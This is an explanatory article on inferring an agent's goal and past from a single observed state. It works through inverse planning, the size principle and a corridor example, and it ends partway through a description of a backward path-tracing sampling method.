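# Inferring an Agent's Goal and Past from a Single Observed Moment

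## Goal inference with and without a record of actions

People can often look at a room, a page or an object and tell what someone did and what that person was trying to do. Cognitive scientists study this as a form of goal inference, the everyday ability to explain behaviour by what a person wants. In most research on goal inference, the observer watches some behaviour. In the problem covered here, the observer sees only a snapshot, the state of a scene at one moment, with no record of what came before or after. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces the problem with three examples: a crime scene, unfinished homework and a six-word story.

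Suppose a detective enters a burgled house and sees a broken kitchen window, a desk with every drawer pulled out, and a television still on its stand. The broken window and open drawers are traces, physical marks or arrangements that an agent left behind. From them the detective infers the burglar's past actions, which were breaking the window, climbing in and searching the desk. The burglar's goal was probably to find something small that people keep in desks, since a burglar who wanted goods to sell would have taken the television. The detective may also forecast what the burglar will do next. If the owner keeps such things at the office too, the burglar may search there.

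A teacher picks up a worksheet with the equation 3x + 5 = 17. The pupil has written 3x = 12 below it and nothing more. The teacher infers that the pupil subtracted 5 from both sides, was trying to find x, and would next have divided by 3.

The story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn", usually credited to Ernest Hemingway, describes only an advertisement. Most readers infer that someone expected a child, bought the shoes, lost the child and now wants to be rid of the shoes. But a shop clearing old stock could place the same advertisement, and so could parents whose baby outgrew the shoes before wearing them. Most readers have therefore chosen one of several pasts that fit the advertisement, and inferred the seller's motive from it.

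### The basic terms, on one street

Formal studies of such inferences use terms from decision theory. Suppose a neighbour lives halfway along a straight street, with a café at the east end and a post office at the west end.

A *state* describes the situation at one moment in enough detail for the problem at hand. Here it is the neighbour's position. An *action* is something she can do in a state, which here means stepping one house east or west. A *path* is the sequence of states she passes through from start to goal. Her *start state* this morning is her own front door.

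A *Markov decision process* combines these into one description of a decision problem. It lists the states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, which represents what the agent wants by giving each state a numerical value, and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. On the street, every step takes the neighbour where he or she intends, but in other problems the outcome of an action can be uncertain. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, use golf as an illustration. The state includes the hole, the score and the position of the ball, each shot carries a penalty of one, and a difficult shot may end up almost anywhere.

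A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. If the neighbour wants coffee, a perfect policy is to step east every time. Researchers usually assume a *noisily rational agent* instead, which sometimes errs but is more likely to take actions that better serve its goal. The standard formula makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × value), where β sets how reliable the agent is. Suppose the value of a step is minus the number of steps left to the café after taking it, so stepping east is worth two more than stepping west. With β at 1.1, the neighbour steps the right way about nine times in ten. With β at zero she wanders at random, and with β at 3 she steps the wrong way about once in 400 steps.

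The *prior* of a goal is its probability before the observer sees anything. The *likelihood* of a goal is the probability of the observation if that goal were the true one. The *posterior* is the goal's probability after the observer has taken the observation into account. Using Bayes' rule, the observer computes the posteriors by multiplying each goal's prior by its likelihood, then rescaling the products so that they add up to one.

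### Working backwards from actions

Inverse planning applies that rule to behaviour. The observer supposes that the agent plans sensibly, and looks for the goal under which a sensible planner would have acted as this one did:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose the neighbour goes to the post office four mornings in five and to the café on the fifth. This morning she steps east, which has probability 0.9 if she wants the café and 0.1 if she wants the post office. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the café and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the post office, so the café's probability rises from 20% to 69%. It rises to 95% after a second step east and to more than 99% after a third. Each action contributes one factor to the product, and a few factors are enough to overturn a strong prior.

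Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason in this way. In their first experiment, 16 people watched animated dots move through a maze containing three marked goals, A, B and C. The instructions described the dots as intelligent aliens. The animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. The screen always showed the alien's starting point and a trail of its entire path so far.

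Viewers inferred the alien's goal by comparing the actions they saw with the actions it could have taken. In one comparison, an alien walked around the end of a wall, with goal A in the upper corner beyond the wall and goal B in the lower corner. When the wall was solid, viewers rated A and B about equally until the alien had passed it, because the route so far was essentially the shortest way to both. When the wall had a gap in the middle, viewers treated the same walk as evidence against B, because an alien that wanted B would have gone through the gap.

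Baker and colleagues compared several assumptions about goals, which their opening example illustrates. A woman walking down a street stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be pursuing one fixed goal erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just finished an errand on the way, such as posting a letter. The researchers built a model for each explanation and added a cruder one that takes an agent's goal to be whatever it last moved towards. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's judgments, where 1 is a perfect match.

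| Assumption about the agent | Judging the goal during the movement | Judging an earlier goal in hindsight | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Errand on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last-movement rule does well in the first column, but every model made much the same prediction on most of those trials. A high correlation there is therefore weak evidence that people infer goals by reasoning backward from how an agent would plan. Better evidence comes from moments when the last step fitted goals A and B equally. At such a moment, after the detour around the wall with a gap, viewers still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the last-movement rule predicted they would rate the two almost equally. The third experiment, which separates the models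 further, showed 23 people several complete routes by one alien and asked how it would travel from a new starting point. When routes from different starts all bent through the same empty square, people inferred that the alien had an intermediate goal there and expected it to visit the square again. No single assumption about goals predicted people's judgments best in every case, and how people choose among these assumptions remains an open question.

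### Agents who plan badly

A model of a noisily rational agent treats mistakes as independent errors at each step, but real mistakes are often errors of planning. For example, a neighbour might set off for the post office, remember halfway that the parcel is on the kitchen table, and walk back. The model treats each step back as a separate error. If each error has a probability of one in ten, six in a row have a probability of one in a million. The modeller can make the return more probable by assuming a much noisier agent, but the agent's actions then provide little evidence about its goal.

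In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) modeled the agent's planning as imperfect, rather than its actions. Their agent looks ahead only as far as a limited, randomly drawn search budget allows. It carries out the resulting partial plan, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The observer's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps a set of hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. As each new state arrives, the algorithm extends plans where needed and gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted that state.

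The main test was a maze of locked doors, single-use keys and three coloured gems. In one run the agent uses its only key on the first door towards the blue gem, without noticing that it needed two other keys first, and can no longer reach the gem. A method that assumes goals are always achievable cannot explain this agent, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm infers that its goal is the blue gem, as a human onlooker would. In another run the agent doubles back for a key it had missed. The comparison model, an older kind that assumes a noisily rational agent, still favoured the wrong gem after the agent turned back, because backtracking is not very improbable under its assumptions.

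Across ten such paths, six of them flawed or failed, the algorithm's goal probabilities correlated with people's at 0.89, against 0.51 for the comparison model. Only eight people took part, so the gap is more trustworthy than the exact figures. Modelling the planning did not help everywhere. Three quarters of the way along the path, the new algorithm ranked the true goal first in 74% of the maze problems and 91% of a set of word-spelling problems. A version of the older model that was given the agents' paths in advance to guide its calculations scored 80% and 96%. The new algorithm's advantages were that it needed far less computation than the ordinary older model and reached a good guess early. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) uses the algorithm to infer what an observed agent wants and believes.

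### How much of the path is enough

On the neighbour's street, two steps are nearly enough to identify the destination, because there are only two and they lie in opposite directions. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, measured how the evidence builds up on a map with 24 destinations. They simulated pedestrians who had stable preferences, sometimes wrongly believed a place was closed, and took nearly the shortest route. They then revealed each walk a tenth at a time.

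A blind guess at a pedestrian's destination would be right about 4% of the time. Guessing from each pedestrian's past habits alone, in effect using only the prior, is right 12.3% of the time. An inverse planner that combined those habits with the formula for noisily rational steps reached 34.8% accuracy at the halfway point, 67.7% with nine tenths of the walk revealed, and 93.1% at the end. Most of the improvement came in the second half of the walk, presumably because neighbouring destinations share most of their route.

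These figures somewhat overstate how well inverse planning works, because the planner's assumption about movement closely matched how the simulator produced the walks. Doering and colleagues treat its score as an approximate ceiling. Their own model, a neural network trained to estimate a pedestrian's preferences and beliefs before predicting the destination, did not have this advantage. It scored 13.9% when given a tenth of the walk, 36.3% with half and 58.5% with nine tenths. Its score fell to 55.6% with the whole walk, even though the pedestrian had by then arrived. The researchers attribute the drop to the network averaging over all the steps, which dilutes the last position. A single state can evidently be more informative about the goal than the long record before it, provided the observer knows that it is the last one.

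### What a snapshot takes away

A photograph might show the neighbour on the pavement, three houses east of her own, without showing which way she is moving.

The inverse planning formula multiplies one factor for each observed action. A photograph records no actions, so the product is empty and equals one for every goal. The posterior therefore equals the prior, and the probability that she is going to the post office stays at 80%. Even the crude last-movement rule needs one movement. Yet the photograph plainly should affect the estimate, since someone who leaves home for the post office has little reason to be standing east of her door.

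That argument assumes she came from home. Perhaps she spent the night at her sister's, next to the café, and is now walking west with a letter to post. Her position favours the café if she started at home, but it fits the post office well if she started at the east end. An observer cannot interpret her position without some view of where she came from, which the photograph does not show.

If the observer had seen some actions, an unknown start would be a modest difficulty. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes a method that lists every combination of a goal and an initial state, weights each by its prior probability, and multiplies that weight by the probability of each new action under that combination. On the street, this works from the first step, because a step east favours the café from any starting point between the two ends. The photograph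 records no steps, so the observer has no actions with which to update the weights.

Chandra and colleagues write that the observer must infer where the agent came from jointly with where it is going. They replace the likelihood of the actions with the likelihood of the observed state, which depends on every place the agent might have started and every path it might have followed from there. The number of paths grows quickly with distance. In a town of square blocks, a person who started five blocks west and five blocks south of where they were seen could have taken any of 252 equally short routes. At ten blocks each way, the number is 184,756. These counts cover only one possible starting point and leave out detours, which have no maximum length. Most of these pasts are individually improbable, but an observer who ignores them all has no basis for saying how probable the observed state was.

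### Four kinds of evidence

Studies of goal inference differ widely in what information the observer has, and results from one setting do not necessarily hold in another.

With a full sequence, the observer sees where the agent started and everything it did up to the moment of judgment. Baker and colleagues' mazes provide such a sequence, as do the animations in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026), in which two agents push objects about, help each other or get in each other's way. The 200 people who watched these animations correctly identified an agent's goal from 36 possibilities only 78% of the time, even though they saw every movement. An observer can also use a record of positions instead of actions. In *Goal inference with Rao-Blackwellized Particle Filters* (2025), the observer cannot see the agent's control inputs, but each change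 of position reveals roughly what the agent did.

A partial sequence of actions may be missing its end, as in Doering and colleagues' half-revealed walks, or have gaps throughout. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tests sequences with gaps throughout, giving the observer the initial state, a list of candidate goals, and some of the agent's actions in the right order. One conventional method counts how many of the actions required for each goal have already appeared. It included the true goal among its top-ranked candidates in 44.8% of problems when it had a tenth of the actions, and in 98.8% when it had them all. The language model GPT-4o improved only from 44.3% to 44.8%, which suggests that it could not combine the additional evidence effectively.

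The order of a person's actions may matter less for inferring their goal than one would think. Soleimani, Chibani and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior*, report that scrambling the order of events in their 15,002 activity episodes made no measurable difference to recognising the overall intention. If this held generally, it would help anyone trying to infer a goal from a scene, because a room often shows what someone did but not in what order. But the researchers assembled their episodes from separate components, so the order of events may carry less information there than it does in life.

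A before-and-after pair gives the observer two states and nothing in between, such as the neighbour at her door at nine o'clock and three houses east at five past. The start is now known, so the observer need only consider paths that join the two points. The change between them provides some of the evidence that an observed action would, but it can mislead. If she ran to the café and back home before the second photograph, she would appear never to have left.

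A snapshot is a single state, which leaves the start, the actions and the goal all open. In practice, observers usually know something about the start from elsewhere. The teacher knows that the worksheet began with the equation and a blank space below it, which makes the homework close to a before-and-after pair. The detective can ask the owner how the desk looked that morning. The reader of the advertisement has nobody to ask and must rely on the words "never worn", which rule out every past in which a child wore the shoes.

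## Scoring a possible goal against one observed state

To infer a goal g from one observed state x, the observer uses Bayes' rule to combine the likelihood p(x | g) with the prior, as before. A photograph doesn't show where the walk started, which path the agent took, or how far into the walk it was when the photograph was taken. To compute the likelihood, Chandra and colleagues assign probabilities to the possible values of these unknowns and sum over all the possibilities.

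### Start, path and moment

Written as a sum over every start state s and every path π from s to g, the likelihood is

p(x | g) = Σ p(s) × p(π | s, g) × p(x | π)

The start prior, p(s), is the observer's belief about where the agent came from. It is trivial if the agent is in a room with one door, but a driver on the way to work could have set out from anywhere in the city. The formula uses p(s) rather than p(s | g) because Chandra and colleagues treat the start and the goal as independent until the observer sees the snapshot.

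The path probability, p(π | s, g), comes from the noisily rational agent. The chance of moving from a state y to the next state y′ is

p(y → y′ | g) ∝ Σₐ exp(β × Q(y, a)) × T(y → y′ | a)

Here Q(y, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state y and then continues sensibly towards g, and T is the probability that the action leads to y′. The expression sums over actions because several actions can lead to the same state. On a street, where every step goes where the walker intends, it reduces to the formula for the neighbour's steps. The probability of the whole path is the product of the step probabilities.

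That leaves p(x | π), the chance that a snapshot of someone on path π shows them at x. The observer does not know when during the walk the snapshot happened, so the natural course is to average over every moment. If the path has n states and each moment is equally likely, the chance of catching the agent at x is the number of moments spent there divided by n. For a path that never doubles back, that is 1/n if the path passes through x and 0 if it does not. This is the size principle. Each point on a long path gets less probability because the same total has to stretch over more points. (Chandra and colleagues write the term with an indicator that is either one or zero, which counts a cell once even if the path crosses it twice. The two versions agree whenever the agent walks directly.)

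The same sum had already appeared in work on traces. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, drew small rooms on a 7-by-7 grid, with three possible goals in the corners, up to three doors, and a pile of cookie crumbs that somebody had dropped. Their model infers the door and the goal together:

p(door, goal | s) ∝ p(door, goal) × Σ p(s | t) × p(t | door, goal)

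Here s is the scene with its crumbs, and the sum runs over every trajectory (path) t. The term p(t | door, goal) is again the product of the probabilities of noisily rational steps. The term p(s | t) is 1/length if the crumbs lie on the path and 0 otherwise, because the model assumes the agent is equally likely to drop them at any point along it. The two models are the same if we replace the crumbs with a person and call the door a start state.

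The last term means something different for a trace. It describes how actions mark the world, and it would have to change for other kinds of marks. Lopez-Brau and colleagues mention a single bare apple tree in a row of trees full of fruit, which shows where someone stopped but gives little information about how they got there. They call the whole process event reconstruction, in which the observer works out what the agent did as a step towards working out why.

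They also made their agents very reliable. They set the noise with a temperature of 0.15. Values are divided by temperature but multiplied by β, so this corresponds to a β of about 6.7. On the neighbour's street, such an agent would step the wrong way about once in 600,000 steps. They kept some randomness because a room usually has several equally short routes to a corner. An ordinary planner would return just one of them, and the model would then treat a person on any of the others as behaving oddly.

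### A corridor with two doors

The following example uses all three terms. A corridor has ten cells, numbered 0 to 9. Visitors enter through a door at cell 0 or a door at cell 5, equally often, and they want something at cell 9 or something at cell 2, also equally often. They walk straight to it. A camera photographs one visitor in cell 4.

An agent that walks directly has one path from each door to each goal, so there are four possible walks. Counting both ends, the walk from 0 to 9 covers ten cells, 5 to 9 covers five, 0 to 2 covers three, and 5 to 2 covers four. Only the walks from 0 to 9 and from 5 to 2 pass through cell 4.

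If the visitor wants goal 9, there is a one-half chance that they came in at 0, and then a one-in-ten chance that the camera caught them in cell 4. Had they come in at 5 they would never have been there. So

p(4 | goal 9) = ½ × 1/10 + ½ × 0 = 0.05

p(4 | goal 2) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1/4 = 0.125

Because the priors are equal, they cancel. The posterior for goal 9 is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.125), or 29%, which leaves 71% for goal 2.

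That preference comes entirely from the size principle. If the observer scored each path 1 for passing through cell 4 and 0 otherwise, the two goals would be equally likely, because each has one compatible door.

Before the photograph, the door and the goal were independent, and each of the four pairings had a probability of 25%. Afterwards only two pairings remain possible, so knowing the door is enough to identify the goal. If a caretaker mentions that the visitor came in at cell 0, the probability of goal 9 rises from 29% to 100%, and if the visitor came in at cell 5, it falls to zero. A second photograph taken one step later would also identify the goal, because a visitor who is by then in cell 5 is heading for 9 and one in cell 3 is heading for 2.

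How tight the tie is depends on where the camera catches the visitor.

| Cell in the photograph | Walks that pass through it | Probability of goal 9 | Probability of the door at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 to 9, 0 to 2 | 23% | 100% |
| 2 | 0 to 9, 0 to 2, 5 to 2 | 15% | 63% |
| 3 or 4 | 0 to 9, 5 to 2 | 29% | 29% |
| 5 | 0 to 9, 5 to 9, 5 to 2 | 55% | 18% |
| 6 to 9 | 0 to 9, 5 to 9 | 100% | 33% |

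In cell 1 the door is certain and the goal is not. In cell 7 the goal is certain even though the door is not, so learning the door would not change the inference about the goal. Lopez-Brau and colleagues open with a similar pair of rooms. The crumbs in one room reveal the door but leave two possible goals, while those in the other reveal the goal but leave two possible doors.

The starting point matters in navigation generally. In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, Masters and Sardina (2019) studied methods that score a goal by the cost of reaching it. They proved that in path-planning problems the resulting probabilities can be calculated from the agent's starting point and current location, whatever it did in between. They also showed how to calculate, from a known start, how close to a goal an agent must be before that goal is guaranteed to be the most probable.

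One observed step is less reliable as a tie-breaker outside a corridor. In some of the block-stacking problems that Gusmão and colleagues gave to language models, the only observed action was picking up a block. One model scored all the candidate goals equally on the grounds that this action did not distinguish them.

### Was the moment random?

The usual justification for the size principle, which decides the corridor example, is that the observer has no reason to think they looked at a special moment. Vision researchers make the same assumption about where a viewer stands. Freeman (1993), in *The Generic Viewpoint Assumption in a Framework for Visual Perception*, considers a shaded image that people see as either a bump lit from the left or a dimple lit from the right. Other shapes could produce the same image, but only if the light came from exactly the angle that lined up with their ridges.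 Freeman treats the angle of the light as unknown and averages over it. The bump and the dimple come out equally probable. On a scale where the bump scores 1, the three shapes that need a specific light angle score between 0.23 and 0.30.

The moment a photograph is taken can play the same role as the angle of the light. A walk from cell 5 to cell 2 puts the visitor in cell 4 at one moment in four, while a walk from cell 0 to cell 9 does so at one moment in ten. Photographing the visitor in cell 4 would therefore be a bigger coincidence on the longer walk.

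A dispute about predicting how long things last reveals a gap in this argument. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed that anything which has lasted some time has an even chance of lasting as long again, and the usual Bayesian derivation of his rule relies on the 1/length term. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, calls that derivation simply wrong. Someone who observes at a random time is more likely to find a long episode in progress than a short one. The chance of finding an episode is proportional to its length, so it cancels the 1/length term exactly.

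Suppose that visitors walk along the corridor at one cell per second and that the camera takes a picture at a random second of the day. Of the pictures with somebody in them, 10 in 22 show the walk from 0 to 9 and 4 in 22 show the walk from 5 to 2, because these walks take 10 and 4 of the 22 seconds that all four walks take in total. Dividing each share by the length of its walk gives 1 in 22 for both, so the answer for cell 4 returns to 50/50.

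Both calculations are correct, but they apply to different cameras. The 29/71 answer holds for a camera that takes exactly one picture of every visitor, at a random point in the walk, and for crumbs if each visitor drops exactly one pile. If people instead shed crumbs at a small constant rate, long walks leave more of them and the preference for short paths nearly disappears. Chandra and colleagues start from an agent who is already on the way and treat the snapshot as a random draw from that agent's path, which amounts to one picture per walk. Whether that suits a given crime scene or security camera depends on how the snapshot was produced, which can't be determined from the scene itself. Neither calculation applies to a moment that an author picked for effect.

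People seem to use something like the 1/length term. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked 350 undergraduates to predict a total from a part, such as a film's final takings from its takings so far. Their model used real statistics for the prior and assumed that one is equally likely to encounter a case at any point on the way to its total. For a film that had taken $40 million, it predicted a total of about $60 million. Dropping the 1/length term would raise the prediction to roughly $100 million or more, so the film question can distinguish predictions made with the term from those made without it. The students' predictions were indistinguishable from the model's for film takings, poem lengths, life spans, running times and terms in the US House of Representatives.

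Findings on how people generalise from examples are more mixed. Under the size principle, a narrow category containing the examples deserves more weight than a broad one. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) found support for this across a varied collection of datasets. *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* (Fernbach, 2006) found that people followed the principle more often when they knew that someone had drawn the examples from the category, but not consistently even then.

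Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, offer a way to describe people who half believe it. In their model an observation is a random draw from the true category with probability θ, and otherwise it merely happens to be consistent with it. Applied to the corridor, this makes the probability of cell 4

(1 − θ)/10 + θ/length

for any path that passes through it. With θ at one, goal 2 gets its 71%, and with θ at zero it gets 50%. An observer halfway between would say 64%. In two experiments with simple one-dimensional categories, Navarro and colleagues found that most people fell somewhere between the extremes but differed widely in where. If that carries over to snapshots, two sensible people could look at the same photograph and disagree by twenty points without either having made a mistake in the arithmetic.

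### Slips and errands

Direct walking is a strong assumption, but relaxing it slightly changes the corridor results only a little. Suppose that one in ten of the people who enter at 5 wanting goal 9 turns the wrong way, steps into cell 4, then walks back. Their path has seven states, so it adds ½ × 1/10 × 1/7, or about 0.007, to the likelihood of goal 9. The posterior for that goal rises from 29% to 31%. If we know that the visitor came in at 5, goal 2 is now about 95% probable instead of certain.

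Allowing for noise matters far more when no direct path to a candidate goal passes through the photographed cell. If the door at 0 is bricked up, the goals are at 7 and 9, and the person is photographed in cell 4, a strict observer gives both goals a likelihood of zero and can't convert these likelihoods into probabilities. An observer who allows for a single wrong turn can compare the five-state path to 7 with the seven-state path to 9. If the wrong turn is equally likely on the way to either goal, goal 7 gets 58%. That is reasonable if the goal must be 7 or 9, but a person found off the direct path to both may well want something else.

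It is hard to decide how much error to allow in the agent's behaviour. Masters and Sardina, in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, show that leading cost-based methods give counter-intuitive probabilities when an agent is only slightly less than rational. They propose measuring how far from optimal the agent's behaviour is likely to be. An observer can do this with a full sequence of actions, but one position cannot show whether the agent took a sensible route to it, so with a snapshot the error allowance has to come from elsewhere.

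An agent with two goals distorts the inference more than an agent who slips. Suppose some visitors fetch something from cell 9 and carry it to cell 2, and this errand has the same prior as each single goal. The errand takes 17 moments from the door at 0 and crosses cell 4 twice, while from the door at 5 it takes 12 moments and crosses cell 4 once. The chance that a photograph of this errand shows the visitor in cell 4, averaged over the two doors, is about 0.10. The errand therefore gets just over a third of the posterior, while goal 9 drops to 18% and goal 2 to 45%.

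The shortcuts also fail. A visitor who came in at 0 is now slightly more likely to be on the errand than heading for 9 alone. A step to the left no longer shows whether the visitor wants goal 2 or has already been to 9. Lopez-Brau and colleagues avoided this problem by telling their participants that every agent had gone directly to one goal. That is a fair way to test the inference, but we can't assume the same of real burglars and neighbours.

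### The wrong doors or the wrong goals

The photograph in cell 4 favours goal 2 by a factor of 2.5, but a strong enough belief that visitors use the door at 0 can outweigh it. The two goals are equally likely if five visitors in seven use that door. In one of their experiments, Lopez-Brau and colleagues showed people which door an agent had used on nine earlier visits. The split was five to four in some rooms and seven to two in others. If five of nine earlier visitors to the corridor had used the door at 0, goal 2 would still lead with a probability of 67%. If seven had, goal 9 would lead with 58%. The same threshold applies to a prior on the goals, so a visitor who wants goal 9 four days in five is probably heading there despite the photograph.

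An observer who doesn't know where the doors are can spread the start prior over all ten cells, as Chandra and colleagues do in one version of their grid. The answer for cell 4 hardly changes, with 65% for goal 2. Someone walking to 2 could have passed through cell 4 from six starts (cells 4 to 9), and someone walking to 9 from five (cells 0 to 4), so the number of starts favors goal 2 only slightly. Most of the preference comes from the shorter walks, which is why someone near an object seems to be heading for it even when nobody knows where they came from.

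It is a separate assumption that the door someone uses is independent of their goal, and people who know a building will often violate it. Someone who wants goal 2 can save a step by using the door at 0, and someone who wants goal 9 can save five by using the door at 5. If everyone chose doors this way, nobody would walk through cells 3 and 4, so an observer who believed that everyone did could not explain the photograph.

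Leaving a goal off the list is worse still, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals. Suppose there is also a noticeboard in cell 4. Visitors who want to read it walk five cells from the door at 0 or two cells from the door at 5, so the likelihood is ½ × (1/5 + 1/2) = 0.35. With equal priors on all three goals, the noticeboard gets 67% of the probability and goal 2 gets 24%. An observer who didn't know about the noticeboard would assign 71% to goal 2, and could not detect the error from the calculation. Chandra and colleagues compute the posterior by going through every goal on a list, so the computation time grows in proportion to the list's length. Research on goal recognition usually rules out errors in the start and in the list by supplying both, as Gusmão and colleagues do.

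### Flips and ties

Some changes to the example reverse the answer while every assumption still holds. If the visitor is in cell 5 instead of cell 4, goal 9 becomes more likely, at 55%, because people who enter by the right-hand door on their way to 9 now count too. In cell 6, goal 9 is certain. The answer also changes if the visitor stays in cell 4 but the corridor is longer and the right-hand door is farther away. With that door at cell 11, the walk from it to goal 2 takes ten cells, the same as the walk from 0 to 9, so the photograph gives no evidence about the goal. With the door at cell 12, goal 9 is slightly more likely, at 52%.

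In other buildings, a photograph showing only the visitor's position would not help identify the goal, whichever cell it showed. If the original corridor had a door and a goal at each end, and everyone walked from one end to the other, people going right and people going left would cover the same ten cells. Every cell would then be equally probable under both goals, and the posterior would stay at 50/50. Only the direction of travel would distinguish the goals. An observer could learn it by finding out which door the visitor entered by, seeing the visitor take a single step, or having a photograph clear enough to show which way the visitor faces.

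If two goals share a location, even the full path doesn't help the observer tell them apart. Visitors who want coffee and visitors who want tea walk to the same cupboard at cell 9, from the same doors and by the same routes. The two goals have equal likelihoods for every start, path and moment, so the observer has only the prior to go on until a visitor opens the coffee or the tea.

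## Sampling the possible pasts

The corridor example was easy to calculate because four walks covered nearly every possibility. Once visitors can take wrong turns, there are too many walks to list, even if we leave out the very long ones. On an open grid, with four directions to choose from at every step, there are about a trillion walks of 20 steps.

Walks that reach the same cell after the same number of steps have the same probabilities for their later steps, so an observer can group them. The observer needs only one running probability for each combination of cell, step count, and whether the walk has already crossed the observed cell. For a 7-by-7 room and walks of up to 100 steps, that is fewer than 10,000 numbers, which a computer can handle easily.

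But a state often includes more than a position. Every door that can be open or shut doubles the number of states, so 20 doors multiply it by about a million. Six lettered blocks can be arranged in stacks in 4,051 ways, ignoring where each stack sits on the table. In large problems, researchers therefore use Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a sum by drawing cases at random and averaging them.

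### Rejection sampling

Lopez-Brau and colleagues used rejection sampling, the simplest such method, in their cookie-crumb study. It simulates many walks from start to goal and keeps only those that match the observation.

In the corridor example, where the visitor is seen in cell 4, the algorithm scores goal 9 by picking one of the two doors at random and simulating a walk from there to cell 9. A walk from the door at 0 crosses cell 4 and scores 1/10, while a walk from the door at 5 misses cell 4 and scores 0. Over many simulations the scores average 0.05, the same likelihood as in the direct calculation. The method is *unbiased*, meaning that its estimates of the likelihood are right on average, though any one of them may be off. For example, if seven of ten simulated walks to goal 9 happen to start at cell 0, and only three of ten walks to goal 2 start at cell 5, the estimated probability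 of goal 9 is 48% instead of 29%.

Half of the corridor walks cross the observed cell, which is an unusually high share. Someone walking to a destination ten blocks east and ten blocks north can take any of 184,756 shortest routes. Only 2,025 of them, or about one in 91, pass the junction two blocks east and eight blocks north of the start. If all the routes are equally likely and a photograph shows the person at that junction, an observer who simulates ten walks has a 90% chance of discarding them all. The destination then scores zero even if it is the true one, and if every candidate destination scores zero, Bayes' rule gives no result.

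Lopez-Brau and colleagues made up for the waste by simulating a million paths, even though the rooms were only 7 by 7. They drew 1,000 combinations of door and goal and simulated 1,000 paths for each combination, which gave about 333,000 paths for each of the three goals.

The waste grows quickly as the evidence gets more detailed. In another experiment, the researchers asked whether one person or two had left two piles of crumbs. For the two-person explanation, their model drew two doors, two goals and two paths at a time, and kept a pair of paths only if each accounted for one of the piles. If one path in ten crosses any given pile, the model keeps only about one pair in 50.

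### Tracing the past backwards

Chandra and colleagues avoid the waste by generating only walks that pass through the observed state x. Any such walk consists of a past that ends at x and a future that starts there, so the likelihood becomes

p(x | g) = Σ p(past) × p(future) / (length of past + length of future)

Here p(past) includes the prior probability of the start as well as the probability of each step from there to x.

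The future is easy to generate. The algorithm places a simulated agent at x and lets it walk to the goal, choosing each step according to its policy. The simulation supplies the length of the future, which the algorithm needs to apply the size principle.

The past is harder to sample because the agent was heading for g and only happened to pass x. Walks simulated from a possible start can therefore miss x, which is the original problem again. The algorithm could instead plan routes from each start to x, but that would take a lot more planning. It would also have to choose the starts, and there may be very many, most of them implausible.

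Chandra and colleagues' solution is to build the past backwards. The algorithm starts at x, picks a state from which the agent could have reached x, then picks a state from which it could have reached that one, and so on. However many steps it takes, the result is a valid path to x.

Chandra and colleagues took the idea from computer graphics. To draw a realistic image of a room, a program has to work out how much light reaches each pixel of a camera after bouncing off walls and furniture. Following light out from the lamps would be wasteful, because most of it never enters the camera. Programs that use *path tracing* therefore start at the camera and follow the light backwards until they reach a lamp. In their analogy, the pixel corresponds to the observed state, each bounce to an action, and the lamp to the start state. The sums have the same form, so methods that graphics researchers developed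 over decades also apply here. The analogy covers only the past, because the light's path ends at the camera but the agent still has to get from the observed state to its goal.

Splitting the walk changes the sum slightly. If a walk crosses x twice, the formula can split it at either crossing, so it counts the walk twice. In effect, the formula scores a walk by its number of visits to x divided by its length. The rejection sampler in Chandra and colleagues' earlier workshop paper also counts visits, but the sampler in the published paper counts a walk with two visits only once.

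### Choosing, stopping and joining

A backward trace involves choices that the agent never made, such as which earlier state to try and when to stop. Each choice could distort the estimate, so the algorithm weights each trace to compensate.

The algorithm chooses the earlier state by *importance sampling*. Suppose the visitor is heading for cell 9 and steps in the right direction nine times in ten. The visitor could have reached cell 4 by a correct step from cell 3, with probability 0.9, or by a mistaken step from cell 5, with probability 0.1. If the algorithm chose between the two with equal probability, half of its traces would include the mistaken step. Chandra and colleagues instead choose each earlier state with probability proportional to exp(α × step probability), where α sets how strongly the choice favors likely steps. When α is 2, the algorithm picks cell 3 with probability 0.832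 and cell 5 with probability 0.168.

It then multiplies the trace's weight by the probability of the step divided by the probability of having picked it. That gives 0.9/0.832, or 1.08, for cell 3 and 0.1/0.168, or 0.60, for cell 5. These weights average one, which is the sum of the two step probabilities. The coin toss would also give the right average, but with weights of 1.8 and 0.2. The gap widens as the trace gets longer. After four steps back in the same direction, the coin-toss weights would be 10.5 and 0.0016, compared with 1.37 and 0.13 for the other rule. When a few rare traces have nearly all the weight, an average over ten traces is unreliable.

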